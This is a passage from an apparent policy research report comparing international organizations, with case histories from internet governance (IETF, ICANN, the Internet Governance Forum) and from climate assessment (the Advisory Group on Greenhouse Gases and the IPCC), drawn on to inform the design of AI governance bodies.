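Counting decisions does not measure their importance. A resolution that founds a scientific panel counts the same as one that congratulates an outgoing chair, although the models adjust for the share of decisions that are binding. Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge that an IGO might pass fewer decisions because each one covers more, but they think a fall more often signals deadlock, as at the World Trade Organization over the past two decades. Their UN data include the Security Council's decisions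 but not those of the General Assembly, which created the UN's AI panel.

More importantly for spin-off bodies, they excluded reports by staff and lower-level bodies, because such reports do not commit the member governments. If an IGO handed a disputed question to ten experts, who published a good report every year while the governments stopped passing resolutions about it, the index would fall. The negative result for delegation is therefore evidence about how governments decide when independent staff are involved, but only weak evidence about how quickly the experts can work.

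### Independence and performance

Lall judged organizations by how well they performed instead of how much they decided. He used ratings that five donor governments gave to 53 organizations, nearly all IGOs, between 2008 and 2013. The governments wanted to know where their aid money was well spent. They assessed whether each organization achieved its aims, kept its costs down and responded to the people it dealt with, using surveys, audits and outside evaluations.

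Lall scored each organization's independence by adding six items, each worth up to one point:

- whether staff propose policies;
- whether staff draft the budget;
- whether staff set the governing body's agenda;
- whether governments decide by majority (one point), by a larger majority (half a point) or unanimously (none);
- what share of contributions comes from outside governments;
- what share of income the organization earns for itself.

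He scored each organization's independence in practice by asking its head what actually happened and taking the financial figures from its accounts. He scored its independence on paper by reading its charter and rules. The two scores were only modestly correlated (0.35), and they differed after rounding to whole points in almost four fifths of the organizations.

The table gives the change in an organization's rating for each extra point of independence, after adjusting for its age, staff size and whether it has field offices. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

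| Who gave the ratings | Organizations rated | Independence in practice | Independence on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 41 | 1.070* | 0.137 |
| Australia | 41 | 1.210* | 0.167 |
| Netherlands | 31 | 0.557* | −0.043 |
| Sweden | 23 | 0.685* | 0.034 |
| Denmark | 17 | 0.156 | 0.112 |
| Average of all five, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 53 | 0.111* | 0.018 |

The governments used different scales, so the first five rows cannot be compared in size. In the last row, an organization with one more point of independence in practice (about one standard deviation) had an average rating about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. One more point of independence on paper was associated with a difference of 0.018, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size. The model with independence in practice explains 22 percent of the variation in the average rating, compared with 3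 percent for the model with independence on paper.

Johnson's measures of insulation are formal rules too. Offshoots may well have fewer vetoes and fewer oversight meetings written into their founding documents, but Lall's evidence suggests that we can infer little from that alone about whether they will do a better job.

The data supported both of Lall's proposed sources of independence in practice, partners and technical difficulty, while formal independence added little. An organization whose staff did their own research to support policy scored about 0.7 points higher than one whose staff did not.

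The main doubt about Lall's result is that governments may reward good performance with independence, rather than independence improving performance. He tested for this by using the technical complexity of an organization's work as an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect performance only through its effect on independence, and the results held. But complex work might also attract better staff, which would improve performance regardless of independence, and Lall concedes that the data cannot rule this out.

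The data on independence also come from the organizations' own heads, and those who run successful organizations may think them more independent than they are. The ratings come from rich donors, although different donors' ratings agreed fairly well with one another and with surveys that covered developing countries. More than three quarters of the organizations work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, where a donor can count vaccinations or meals. There is no equally simple way to tell whether a scientific assessment of AI has done its job.

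Size seems to matter little, at least in these data, where the number of staff had no consistent relationship with the ratings. The Private Infrastructure Development Group, which attracts private investment to projects in poor countries, was among the best performers with nine member states and fewer than 50 staff. A very small body can therefore do well, but this one had money to invest and a narrow task.

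### The World Food Programme and its parent

Lall's comparison of two food agencies is especially useful here because one is a spin-off of the other. The UN and its Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) founded the World Food Programme (WFP) in 1962 to deliver food aid. FAO staff had campaigned for such a body for more than a decade. Major food exporters, including the United States, had blocked a 1946 plan for a World Food Board because they feared it would lower farm prices.

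Almost every state belongs to both the World Food Programme (WFP) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Each has about 4,000 staff and a charter that gives staff wide powers. Yet among 50 organizations that the United Kingdom or Australia rated, the WFP had the eighth-highest average rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest.

At the FAO, governments took back the powers that the charter gave to staff. The charter tells the director-general to propose policies and draft the budget, but committees of government delegates do most of this. The charter also provides for majority voting, but governments almost always decide by consensus, even on some matters where the rules require a two-thirds vote. From 1980, richer states that disliked the organization's direction delayed or withheld their contributions and sometimes threatened to leave.

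WFP staff write the plans and the budget, and the governing board approves nearly all their proposals. The board usually decides by consensus, but it votes fairly often on politically sensitive matters. The possibility of a vote changes how governments behave. During the Cold War, the United States informally opposed food projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other allies of the Soviet Union, but in most cases it let them pass by consensus because it expected to lose a vote.

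The FAO and the WFP received similar shares of their contributions from sources other than governments, 12 percent and 15 percent over about a decade. But the WFP had partners with a stake in its work. It relied on about 1,250 charities and other non-governmental groups to hand out food, and its partners spent 82 times as much as it did, compared with 7 times for the FAO. Charities such as CARE and Save the Children lobbied the United States to accept food purchases closer to where people were hungry, which American producers had reason to dislike.

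Some of the contrast between the FAO and the WFP comes from the kind of work they do. Lall points out that administration took up about a fifth of the FAO's spending for most of its history but only 7 percent of the WFP's. An agency that ships millions of tons of food will have a lower administrative share than one that mainly collects statistics and gives advice. Donors can also see food arrive, while better farming policy takes years to show results and depends on national governments.

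The case supports the theory that a spin-off can escape interference that holds back its parent. But this spin-off escaped it by doing a different job from its parent's, one that involved trucks, warehouses and more than a thousand allies. An AI body that mostly writes reports is closer to the FAO in this respect.

### Which organizations survive

Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan found that about a third of the IGOs that existed in 1981 were defunct by 1992. About 39 percent of the IGOs that states have created since 1815 no longer exist.

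International organizations with large and varied memberships tend to last longer than those with few members. One plausible reason is that a large organization can more easily absorb the loss of a member. If three governments leave a body funded equally by ten, it loses 30 percent of its income, while a body funded equally by 193 would lose less than 2 percent. Real contributions are far from equal, so the departure of a single large donor can hurt even a big organization.

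Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that one in six withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 was followed by the death of the organization. They argue that a single departure rarely kills an organization, because the remaining members adapt or unite. Several departures are more dangerous, since they can take away much of the money and leadership. When the dominant power in a region leaves, the shock may even push the others to make reforms that help the organization survive. For a small AI body whose members include most of the leading AI powers, two or three coordinated exits would therefore be more dangerous than one.

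It is less clear whether offshoots die sooner than IGOs that states founded alone. Johnson cites Shanks and colleagues' description of the state-founded IGOs as a "relatively stable core", around which the number of offshoots has grown quickly. This hints at faster turnover among offshoots, but their number could also grow quickly through many births, without a high death rate. Johnson's finding that staff helped create 65 percent of IGOs doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only today's IGOs. If offshoots did die sooner, the share among all IGOs ever founded would be higher.

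Survival is also a poor measure of success. Of the international economic organizations that have existed since 1950, about 52 percent are functioning, 10 percent are essentially defunct, and 38 percent still operate but make no progress on their mandates. A body that closes early may have succeeded by finishing its task. Mergers are harder to classify because when an IGO absorbs a smaller body, as the OECD absorbed GPAI, the work may continue after the separate organization is gone.

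Evidence on overlapping organizations is more worrying for anyone who fears that adding bodies dilutes the authority of each. An IGO is more likely to survive if its work overlaps with that of older IGOs that share some of its members, and the link is strongest where most of the great powers jointly dominate the organization. Sommerer and colleagues also found that an IGO's long-term output grew faster when more IGOs operated in its region, whereas earlier research on economic organizations had found that those with similar neighbors struggle to stay active. None of these data sets measures authority, so each body could have less of it even as the number of bodies and decisions grows.

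### Bodies outside the data

States create a formal IGO through a binding agreement and an informal one through a non-binding text, such as a summit declaration. An informal organization may still have regular meetings, a secretariat and a large program of work. Most statistical research counts only formal IGOs. Most of these data sets would therefore omit the international network of AI safety institutes, which grew out of a summit, even if researchers extended them to the present.

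The omission matters because formal and informal bodies may differ in more than their paperwork. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger 2016) argues that the choice between them depends partly on how governments form their preferences in domestic politics, which earlier theories of institutional design had mostly left out. Governments that choose an informal body may thus differ from those that sign a treaty in ways that also affect how the body performs. A result about formal IGOs, such as the benefit of pooling, may not apply to a body that never takes a formal vote.

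Dates and legal form also exclude most of the eight bodies compared here from these studies. Five of them, from the biodiversity platform of 2012 to the UN's AI panel of 2025, began after Johnson's 2008 directory and after the last year that Sommerer and colleagues covered. Two others, ICANN and the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, have never had member states. Only the IPCC resembles the bodies these researchers counted, and Johnson uses it as a case study of how staff and a powerful government can share the design of a new body.

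## Case histories from internet governance

The bodies that coordinate the internet have track records covering decades, while the AI bodies have existed for only a few years. Some internet bodies maintain things that other people's equipment depends on, such as technical standards or the master list of domain names. Others advise governments or host their discussions.

### How the IETF decides

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers on different networks exchange data. Engineers from US-funded research networks started it in 1986. It is a spin-off body only in a broad sense, because it took up work that formal standards bodies, including a committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), were also trying to do. Anyone may take part and there is no membership list, so the IETF has no defined group of eligible voters.

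The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) makes decisions by "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes the method in detail. The chair of a working group asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group examines each objection and may change the text or persuade the objector. If someone still objects, the chair can move ahead anyway, provided the group has understood the problem and has a reason for accepting it. The objector may appeal. A chair sometimes asks people to hum for or against a proposal to get a sense of the room, but the humming is meant to start a discussion.

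In a UN committee, a delegate can object without a good reason, and the chair cannot rule that others have answered the objection. Under rough consensus, the reasons for an objection matter more than the number of people who object. A large majority cannot ignore a technical flaw, and one person who keeps refusing cannot "stop the process cold". Suppose 100 participants each have an independent 2 percent chance of objecting to a text. The text passes 13 percent of the time if any objection can block it, and 82 percent of the time if the group can answer nine objections in ten.

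The IETF's method of rough consensus depends on having something to test. In 1992 the engineer David Clark told an IETF meeting that its participants rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Running code is software that already works, and it counts for more in an argument than a design on paper, but it cannot settle an objection about sovereignty. IETF standards are also voluntary, so an engineer who loses an argument can decline to use the result and has less reason to keep objecting than a government negotiating a treaty.

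Even engineers have trouble with the method. Resnick complains that participants increasingly treat humming as a vote. Some also trade objections, each dropping a complaint about the other's proposal, which leaves both problems in the standard.

### How TCP/IP overtook OSI

In 1975 an international group of network researchers, chaired by Vint Cerf, offered a common design to the ITU's committee on telephone and telegraph standards. Telecom engineers dominated the committee and rejected the design as risky and untested. Cerf resigned as chair and went to work with Robert Kahn at ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. There the two worked with a small community of contractors to develop TCP/IP, the protocols that still carry internet traffic. In *The Internet That Wasn't*, Russell (2013) points out that they could control this environment.

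Many of Cerf's former colleagues turned to ISO, which set up a committee for Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of standards for connecting any two computers. Every standard had to pass through four stages, and any interested party could take part. Hundreds of engineers came to the meetings, where they argued even over the difference between "will comply" and "should comply". Computer scientists wanted to send each packet of data separately, while telecom engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a telephone call. The committee included both options, which made OSI bigger and more complicated.

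| Year | TCP/IP | OSI |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Cerf and Kahn publish the design | |
| 1977 | | ISO forms the committee |
| 1983 | ARPA's network switches to TCP/IP on January 1 | |
| 1984 | | The reference model, a plan in seven layers, becomes an international standard |
| 1985 | | The US National Research Council advises the Defense Department to move to OSI |
| 1988 | | The US Commerce Department requires OSI in computers that federal agencies buy after August 1990 |
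| 1989 | | The OSI advocate Brian Carpenter gives a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and gets a standing ovation |
| 1992 | The US opens its subsidized backbone network to commercial traffic | |
| Mid-1990s | | The project ends |

Drafting speed only partly explains why TCP/IP prevailed over OSI. TCP/IP took nine years to go from a published design to compulsory use on ARPA's network, and ISO took seven to go from a new committee to a reference model. But by 1984 people were using TCP/IP every day, while the OSI model was a plan whose individual protocols had yet to follow. Organizations that needed to connect their computers right away chose TCP/IP because it already worked, even though the governments of most rich countries, including the United States, officially favored OSI.

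ARPA and another US defense agency also paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, and contractors who wanted to stay on the network in 1983 had to adopt them, so the earliest users had little choice. Russell's 2014 book argues that the OSI process was in an important sense the more open of the two, while the internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy (summarized by Andrew Sullivan in an email quoted in Crocker (2026), *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*). Some of the speed that people credit to rough consensus probably came from having a single patron.

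The IETF's participants also defended their independence from their own leaders. In July 1992, when the internet was running short of addresses, the board that supervised the engineers' work recommended considering a protocol from OSI. Hundreds of engineers protested and threw the leaders out. The protocol they designed instead, IP version 6, was ready in 1996 but carried only about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013. Its share has grown a great deal since. The IETF could not order anyone to switch, and most operators saw no urgent reason to.

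### ICANN and its American contract

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. A name leads to the same place everywhere only if everyone consults the same master list of top-level domains, such as .org or Brazil's .br. In the 1990s, US government contractors looked after this list, called the root zone. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept the central records, and the company Network Solutions registered names.

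In 1997 a committee that included ITU officials proposed seven new top-level domains and a new governing structure based in Geneva. The ITU's secretariat hosted the signing of the agreement. The US State Department complained that the secretariat had acted without its member governments' authority, and the US government rejected the plan. IGO staff often succeed in founding new bodies, but in this case the US government held the domain name contracts and opposed them.

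Postel tested the system in January 1998. Twelve organizations ran the root servers, the machines that publish the master list. Postel emailed eight of them and asked them to copy the list from a computer he controlled instead of from Network Solutions, and they did. A White House adviser soon made him reverse the change, but the operators had redirected much of the internet's naming system because someone they trusted asked them to.

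In June 1998 the US Commerce Department invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation to take over managing the domain name system. ICANN incorporated in California on September 30 and signed an agreement with the department in November, so set-up took less than six months. The department expected to step back within about two years, but it kept a contract with ICANN and had to authorize each change to the root zone until 2016.

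ICANN's mandate came from a single government, and no treaty obliges anyone else to accept its decisions. The root server operators choose to publish ICANN's list, and internet providers choose to consult it. A provider that switched to another list would cut its customers off from some of the names everyone else can reach, and this loss grows as more providers use ICANN's list. ICANN acquired its authority through this habitual use, and the IETF acquired its own in much the same way, as equipment makers adopted its standards to sell products that would connect.

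### Why many governments wanted the ITU

Many governments disliked this arrangement because one state could hold up changes to a list that included every other country's domain. Brazil, China, India and South Africa were among those that wanted intergovernmental oversight. The ITU was an obvious candidate because nearly every state belongs to it, each has one vote, and it already assigned telephone country codes. Opponents expected an intergovernmental body to be slow and worried that it would help governments censor.

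In 2005 ICANN was about to approve .xxx, a domain for pornography. The US Commerce Department, which had received thousands of complaints, asked for a delay. So did the chair of the committee through which governments advise ICANN. ICANN's board postponed the decision, rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it in 2011. Other governments shared the US objection, but only the US also had the power to refuse the change to the root zone.

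Governments split when they came closest to giving the ITU a role in internet governance. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 states signed a revised telecommunications treaty, but 55 did not, many because they feared it would draw the ITU into running the internet. A year later, Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance made US oversight of the domain name system harder to defend. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up this role, on condition that the replacement had broad support and was neither government-led nor intergovernmental.

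The US Commerce Department's contract with ICANN lapsed on October 1, 2016, after a federal judge refused a request by four US states to stop the handover. The department no longer had to authorize changes to the internet's root zone, and internet users would have noticed no difference that day. ICANN's new bylaws instead gave a group of businesses, technical bodies, users and governments the power to reject budgets and remove directors. Governments still only advise on policy, but rejecting advice they have agreed on without a formal objection now takes 60 percent of the board. ICANN remains a California corporation, subject to American law.

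### A working group for a deadlocked summit

Meanwhile, the dispute had reached the UN. At the first half of its World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), in Geneva in December 2003, governments agreed on principles for the digital world but not on who should govern the internet or pay to connect poorer countries. They handed each question to a small group and planned to meet again in Tunis in November 2005.

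The Secretary-General set up the Working Group on Internet Governance in November 2004. Its 40 members came from governments, companies, civil society and universities, and they took part as equals. Their report, dated June 2005 and published the following month, defined internet governance as the development and application of shared rules and programs by governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles". It also proposed an Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a place for discussion without power to decide. For the hardest question, who should oversee ICANN, the members offered four models:

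| Model | Who would oversee ICANN |
|---|---|
| Global Internet Council | Governments, through a UN-linked council that would take over the US Commerce Department's role |
| No new overseer | Nobody new, though governments' advisory committee at ICANN might become stronger |
| International Internet Council | A council led by governments, with no single government in a dominant position |
| Three linked bodies | A policy council led by governments, supervising an internationalized ICANN tied to the UN, with a separate discussion forum |

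None of the four won consensus even inside the group, according to the IGF's (2025) published record of a reunion of the group's members. Governments took the rest of the report to Tunis, where they adopted the definition, asked the Secretary-General to convene the forum, and left ICANN's role unchanged. As a concession to the critics, they promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments on internet policy, without saying what that would involve.

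The working group did well on the three measures of speed. Setting it up took eleven months from the end of the Geneva meeting, the report took about eight more, and uptake followed about four months after publication. The deadline helped, because governments had already set the date when they would have to make a decision.

Governments, though, took up the proposals that were easiest to accept, a definition and a forum for discussion, which gave nobody power over anybody else. On oversight, where governments' interests conflicted, the group's 40 members could list the options but could not narrow them down. Two later UN working groups on enhanced cooperation did no better. The financing group's work led to a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund, which died in 2009, according to *WSIS+20*, a CircleID essay by Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who had served on the internet group.

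### The Internet Governance Forum and its permanent mandate

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) first met in Athens in 2006. Its mandate was temporary until 2025, and the last renewal, in 2015, was for ten years. It grew steadily. According to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026), its 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, had more than 9,000 participants and over 260 sessions. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have copied the format.

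Supporters of the Internet Governance Forum acknowledge that attendance does not show that its ideas are being adopted. Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026), in *Beyond permanence*, draw on a webinar at which the consultant David Souter asked how much the forum affects thinking in major governments, the World Bank or technology companies' boardrooms. They find few mechanisms for getting its ideas into policy. The "Messages" that sum up each annual meeting are selected overnight from extracts that workshop organizers send in, a process that Cassa and Esterhuysen think would not stand up to scrutiny elsewhere. The forum may well have influenced people who went on to make policy, but this influence is hard to trace.

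In 2025 the General Assembly had to decide whether the forum should continue. Kleinwächter's account of the talks shows how laborious consensus can be. Drafts circulated from June, and governments began the final round on December 9, with companies and campaigners excluded. Two days later most of the 127 paragraphs were in square brackets. The two ambassadors in charge tried a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. A handful of governments objected, 55 paragraphs were still in dispute, and the United States said it could not support the document. The Assembly's president then put together a final version overnight, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on December 17.

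Nobody challenged the proposal to make the forum permanent, but governments fought about money and about their own role in running the internet, as they had in 2005. Some wanted a separate track inside the forum where governments alone could negotiate recommendations. The compromise asks the forum to set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". The United States dissociated itself from parts of the document, including references to the UN's AI panel, but still supported the multistakeholder approach, in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society govern together.

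The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* makes the Internet Governance Forum "a permanent forum of the United Nations", with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs and staff and money under UN budget procedures. Until then, voluntary contributions to a trust fund managed by the department had paid for the secretariat. The change is a partial case of reabsorption, the return of a spin-off body into an intergovernmental organization. The forum had always met under UN auspices, but it had depended on the UN's budget much less than an ordinary UN body does.

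Supporters think this makes the forum more secure, because governments can no longer close it simply by failing to renew its mandate. It may also be able to take up subjects that some governments dislike. In *Twenty Years On*, Payne and McDonald (2026) of the advocacy group Global Partners Digital call the review a "defensive success" because governments that wanted a purely intergovernmental system did not get one. Kleinwächter is also pleased, and counts 51 references to the multistakeholder approach in the new text, up from 19 in the 2015 text.

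Others fear that governments will capture the forum. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had wanted the forum to leave the UN and become an independent institution alongside ICANN. It now asks whether the forum will make the UN more open or the UN will make internet governance more governmental. Its researchers also object to the 2005 definition because the words "respective roles" put governments in charge of public policy, and they think nobody can separate those roles in practice. Kleinwächter's count of references is weak evidence against this worry, because governments can mention the approach often and still restrict it. The RCC, a regional association of communications administrations, reads the same resolution as support for a multilateral approach, meaning one run by governments.

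Funding so far gives limited support to either reading. UN officials told the Assembly that the decision would require $1,266,400 and six posts in the department, and that they could deliver only if the UN had enough cash, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the Assembly approved a 2026 budget that month with almost 19 percent fewer posts. In January 2026 the United States withdrew from the department that hosts the forum. UN DESA's *Implementing the IGF permanent mandate* (2026) reports that participants at an expert meeting in April expected the regular budget to cover only part of the costs, and most of the money for staff, premises and activities to still come from outside.

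ICANN has helped to fill the gap with a one-time contribution of $1 million, which its board approved in June 2026 (Atohoun, *ICANN Announces US$ 1 Million Contribution to Support the Internet Governance Forum*, 2026). That is almost as much as the extra money UN officials had requested for the department. As long as donors pay most of the forum's bills, governments cannot easily control it through the UN budget, but it also cannot survive on that budget. The new dialogue among governments is probably a better place to watch for capture, especially if officials begin to settle positions there before the other participants arrive. The forum also competes with newer UN meetings, including the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its next annual meeting, the first since the decision, opens in Nairobi on December 14, 2026 (Media Rights Agenda, *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for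 Session Proposals for 2026 IGF*, 2026).

### Why ICANN survived

ICANN has outlasted two decades of attempts to replace it or put it under intergovernmental control. American backing, technical need and good procedure could each explain its survival, and each explanation has different implications for anyone hoping to copy ICANN.

There is strong evidence that ICANN depended on American backing in its early years. The United States rejected the Geneva plan in 1997, chose the form of the new body, kept the contract through the WSIS dispute and ruled out an intergovernmental successor in 2014. If ICANN had depended only on the contract, its opponents should have gained ground after the contract ended in 2016. They have not, and the 2025 resolution did not change ICANN's position. This is an imperfect test, because the United States has stayed friendly to ICANN and the corporation is still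 subject to American courts. But it suggests that by 2016 ICANN could manage without the contract.

Leaving the official root is hard for technical reasons. Companies such as AlterNIC in the 1990s and New.net from 2001 sold names outside it. Most people could not reach those names because their internet providers did not consult the rival lists, so few customers wanted them. But the need for a single list does not explain why ICANN should keep it. The ITU coordinates telephone country codes, which also have to be unique, and operators follow its list too. Had governments given the root zone to the ITU in 1998, the need for a single list would probably have kept it there.

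Good procedure is the weakest of the three explanations for ICANN's survival in its first decade. In 2000 ICANN let internet users around the world elect five of its directors online, then abandoned such elections. In 2002 its president argued that it could not succeed without thorough reform. Operators still kept using the root zone. Procedure mattered more between 2014 and 2016, when the Commerce Department would not give up its oversight of ICANN without a plan that had broad support, and ICANN's critics used the opportunity to win the right to remove directors. Better procedure seems to have helped ICANN gain independence, but by then it had already survived its early years.

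The United States mostly decided who would run the root zone, the internet's list of top-level domains, and the need for a single list made whoever ran it hard to replace. A body that publishes assessments of AI lacks that protection, because regulators can ignore its reports without being cut off from anything. A shared format for AI accident reports or tests would be more like the root zone, but whoever ran it would still need the largest companies or a powerful government to adopt it early.

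## Case histories from climate and biodiversity assessment

A scientific assessment reviews existing research for decision-makers, who are free to ignore it. In both climate and biodiversity, independent experts reported first, and governments later set up their own panels to do similar work. Comparing the two reports in each field gives some idea of what makes governments pay attention.

### The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

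In October 1985 scientists from many countries met in Villach, Austria, at the invitation of UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions. They agreed that in the first half of the twenty-first century the world would warm more than it ever had in human history, and they urged scientists and policymakers to start comparing policies. Franz (1997) argues in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* that the science was mostly familiar, but the participants' readiness to draw urgent policy conclusions from it was new. They attended in a personal capacity, so their conclusions committed no government.

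The three sponsors then founded the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) lists six members, two from each sponsor, though some accounts give seven. One member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later said that the group had "no money and no muscle". It did not have to report to governments, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies, and nobody had specified which issues it should cover. One observer compared the members to private consultants working for the heads of the three organizations.

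Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in late 1987, in Villach and in Bellagio, Italy. Many of the group's members were too busy to have much influence on the workshops. The participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to 20 to 50 millimeters per decade. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto, which grew out of the Bellagio workshop, called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below their 1988 level by 2005. Most of the 300 or so people there were experts, and few were ministers.

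These proposals were specific enough for a government to turn into policy. But Agrawala notes that even ten years later the evidence for a single worldwide threshold was questionable. Deciding how much warming is tolerable is also a value judgment, which scientists have no special qualification to make. Governments missed the Toronto target. By 2005 global emissions were more than a third above the 1988 level, according to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026).

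Some participants at Bellagio preferred limiting total warming to 2°C, and governments adopted a version of that limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The limit gained many other advocates in the intervening 28 years, so it is hard to say how much Bellagio contributed.

### Why the United States wanted a panel of governments

Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, had recently overseen a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted another on climate. After Villach he wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, asking for American action. A board of federal agencies discussed the letter in 1986. Most of them opposed starting treaty negotiations, but they disagreed about the science and about what to do next. They compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science, which gave each side something:

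| Who | Position | What an intergovernmental assessment offered |
|---|---|---|
| White House | The evidence did not justify expensive action | More time for study before any decision |
| Department of Energy | The Villach report was a poor basis for a treaty because government officials had not prepared it | A role for officials |
| Environmental Protection Agency and State Department | A treaty was a good idea, once governments had helped to settle the disputed science | Governments that knew the subject and might later sign |

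The Department of Energy may have had another reason to object. Its own climate assessment had competed with the Villach workshops for scientists, and its officials had tried, with little success, to promote that assessment at Villach.

US officials also did not want Tolba to dominate climate policy as he had dominated ozone, because he had alienated American allies in Latin America. They therefore proposed that the WMO and UNEP jointly sponsor the new body. The American Institute of Physics adds that conservatives in the administration feared the statements that the Advisory Group's independent scientists were likely to encourage. According to Skodvin's *Origin and Design*, the United States probably also wanted more control over any discussion of cutting emissions, which had no political forum yet.

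The WMO's Executive Council asked for an intergovernmental mechanism in June 1987, three months before the first of the Advisory Group's workshops and a year before Toronto. Agrawala shows that these dates rule out the usual account, in which the Bellagio report led to Toronto and Toronto to the IPCC. Governments had decided on a different kind of body before the group had produced anything. They objected to the group's design, and perhaps to what they expected it to recommend. Pearce and Mahony (2023) describe the group as small, underfunded and arguably too distant from the policy process to be effective.

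Most climate scientists joined the IPCC's work instead of the Advisory Group's, and the group held its last meeting in 1990, though nobody formally abolished it. Its workshop papers came out that year in four volumes, but the IPCC's first report overshadowed them.

| | Advisory Group | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Call for a new body | October 1985 | June 1987 |
| Start of work | July 1986 (9 months later) | November 1988 (17 months later) |
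| First main output | Bellagio proposals, November 1987 (16 months later) | First report, August 1990 (21 months later) |
| What followed | Toronto's call for a 20 percent cut, June 1988 | Treaty talks from February 1991, treaty signed in June 1992 |

The Advisory Group took 25 months from the first call to its main output, and the IPCC took 38. That is a modest lead, given that the Advisory Group had six members and the IPCC had to bring in dozens of governments. The group lost its lead because no government was waiting for its advice. With hindsight, Agrawala thinks governments could have skipped the Advisory Group and set up an intergovernmental assessment straight after Villach.

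### How the IPCC writes and approves a report

The IPCC's members are states, not scientists. Its work falls to three working groups, which originally covered the science, the impacts of climate change and possible responses. Under the rules the panel adopted in 1993, a report goes through these steps:

1. Governments meet in plenary (a session of all members) and set the agenda for the next report.
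2. Governments and other organizations nominate experts, and the chairs of the working groups choose writing teams from them. The authors are unpaid.
3. Outside experts review the draft. Governments then review it, along with the experts from the first round.
4. The authors revise the text, while a small technical staff checks how they have dealt with the comments.
5. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. They accept the longer chapters without going through each sentence.

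Drafting and review usually took eighteen months to two years in the 1990s. About 700 experts from 58 countries commented on the first draft of the 1995 report on impacts.

Nobody had planned line-by-line approval when the panel began. In 1990 each working group arranged its own review, or none, and governments then argued over the summaries in Sundsvall, Sweden. A British diplomat who was there recalled that the meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates gathered at the front of the hall shouting at each other. The panel came close to deadlock, and in 1993 it wrote the procedure into its rules.

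At a 1995 meeting in Madrid, delegates took a day and a half to approve the final sentences of the summary, including one on whether people were changing the climate. After midnight, when the interpreters had gone home, Bolin, by then the IPCC's chair, suggested calling the human influence "discernible" instead of "appreciable" in that sentence. The delegates applauded, and the gavel fell before the Saudi delegate could object. The sentence reads awkwardly, but it became the best-known line of the report. Timothy Wirth, the chief US climate negotiator, was among those who used it to argue that governments should stop debating the science and commit to a binding treaty.

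Governments fight over emphasis because many true statements favor one side or another. Developing countries want a summary to mention that industrialized countries produced most past emissions, while industrialized countries want it to mention that developing countries will produce most future ones. Oil exporters want to stress uncertainty, and low-lying island states want plain language about risk. The agreed text is usually vaguer than what the experts at Villach and Bellagio wrote, but Agrawala considers it easier to defend scientifically.

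Governments can also refuse to approve a report, as they did in July 1995 with the one on responses. Its authors had valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Agrawala suspects that the authors had dismissed critical reviews.

The procedure has slowed the panel, which completed six full reports in its first 34 years. Skodvin explains that the panel answered accusations of political influence with increasingly detailed rules, which made each assessment longer and more complicated.

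Treaty negotiators complained about the delays as early as 1994. Raúl Estrada, who then chaired the talks under the climate convention, said that when he asked the panel for information, he was told it had its own program of work. He had hoped to use the results of an April workshop at a meeting that August, but the panel postponed the workshop until October.

The panel responded with two faster products. Special Reports cover one subject and take a year or two. Technical Papers, introduced in 1996, took about six months because they drew only on text that governments had already approved and so did not need a new line-by-line session. This method works as long as the approved text stays current, which would be hard in a field that moves as quickly as AI. Agrawala also proposed letting a large majority approve summaries, since usually only one or two governments hold up the text.

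### Why no single government controlled the panel

The United States had more influence than anyone else over the IPCC's founding. It also chaired the working group on responses to climate change, and reportedly used that position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent. The American Institute of Physics describes the rule of complete consensus as a deliberate "recipe for paralysis". But the panel's 1990 report on the science made it harder for the United States to argue that uncertainty justified delay.

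Agrawala argues that the US agencies, UNEP, the WMO and the other governments had conflicting aims and could not agree on who should run the IPCC, so they all accepted open procedures and an independent scientist, Bolin, as chair. His reputation attracted other respected scientists, and as more of them joined, it became harder for a government to impose its wishes on the panel. Agrawala thinks the panel could have failed if it had had a single founder or a chair of lesser standing.

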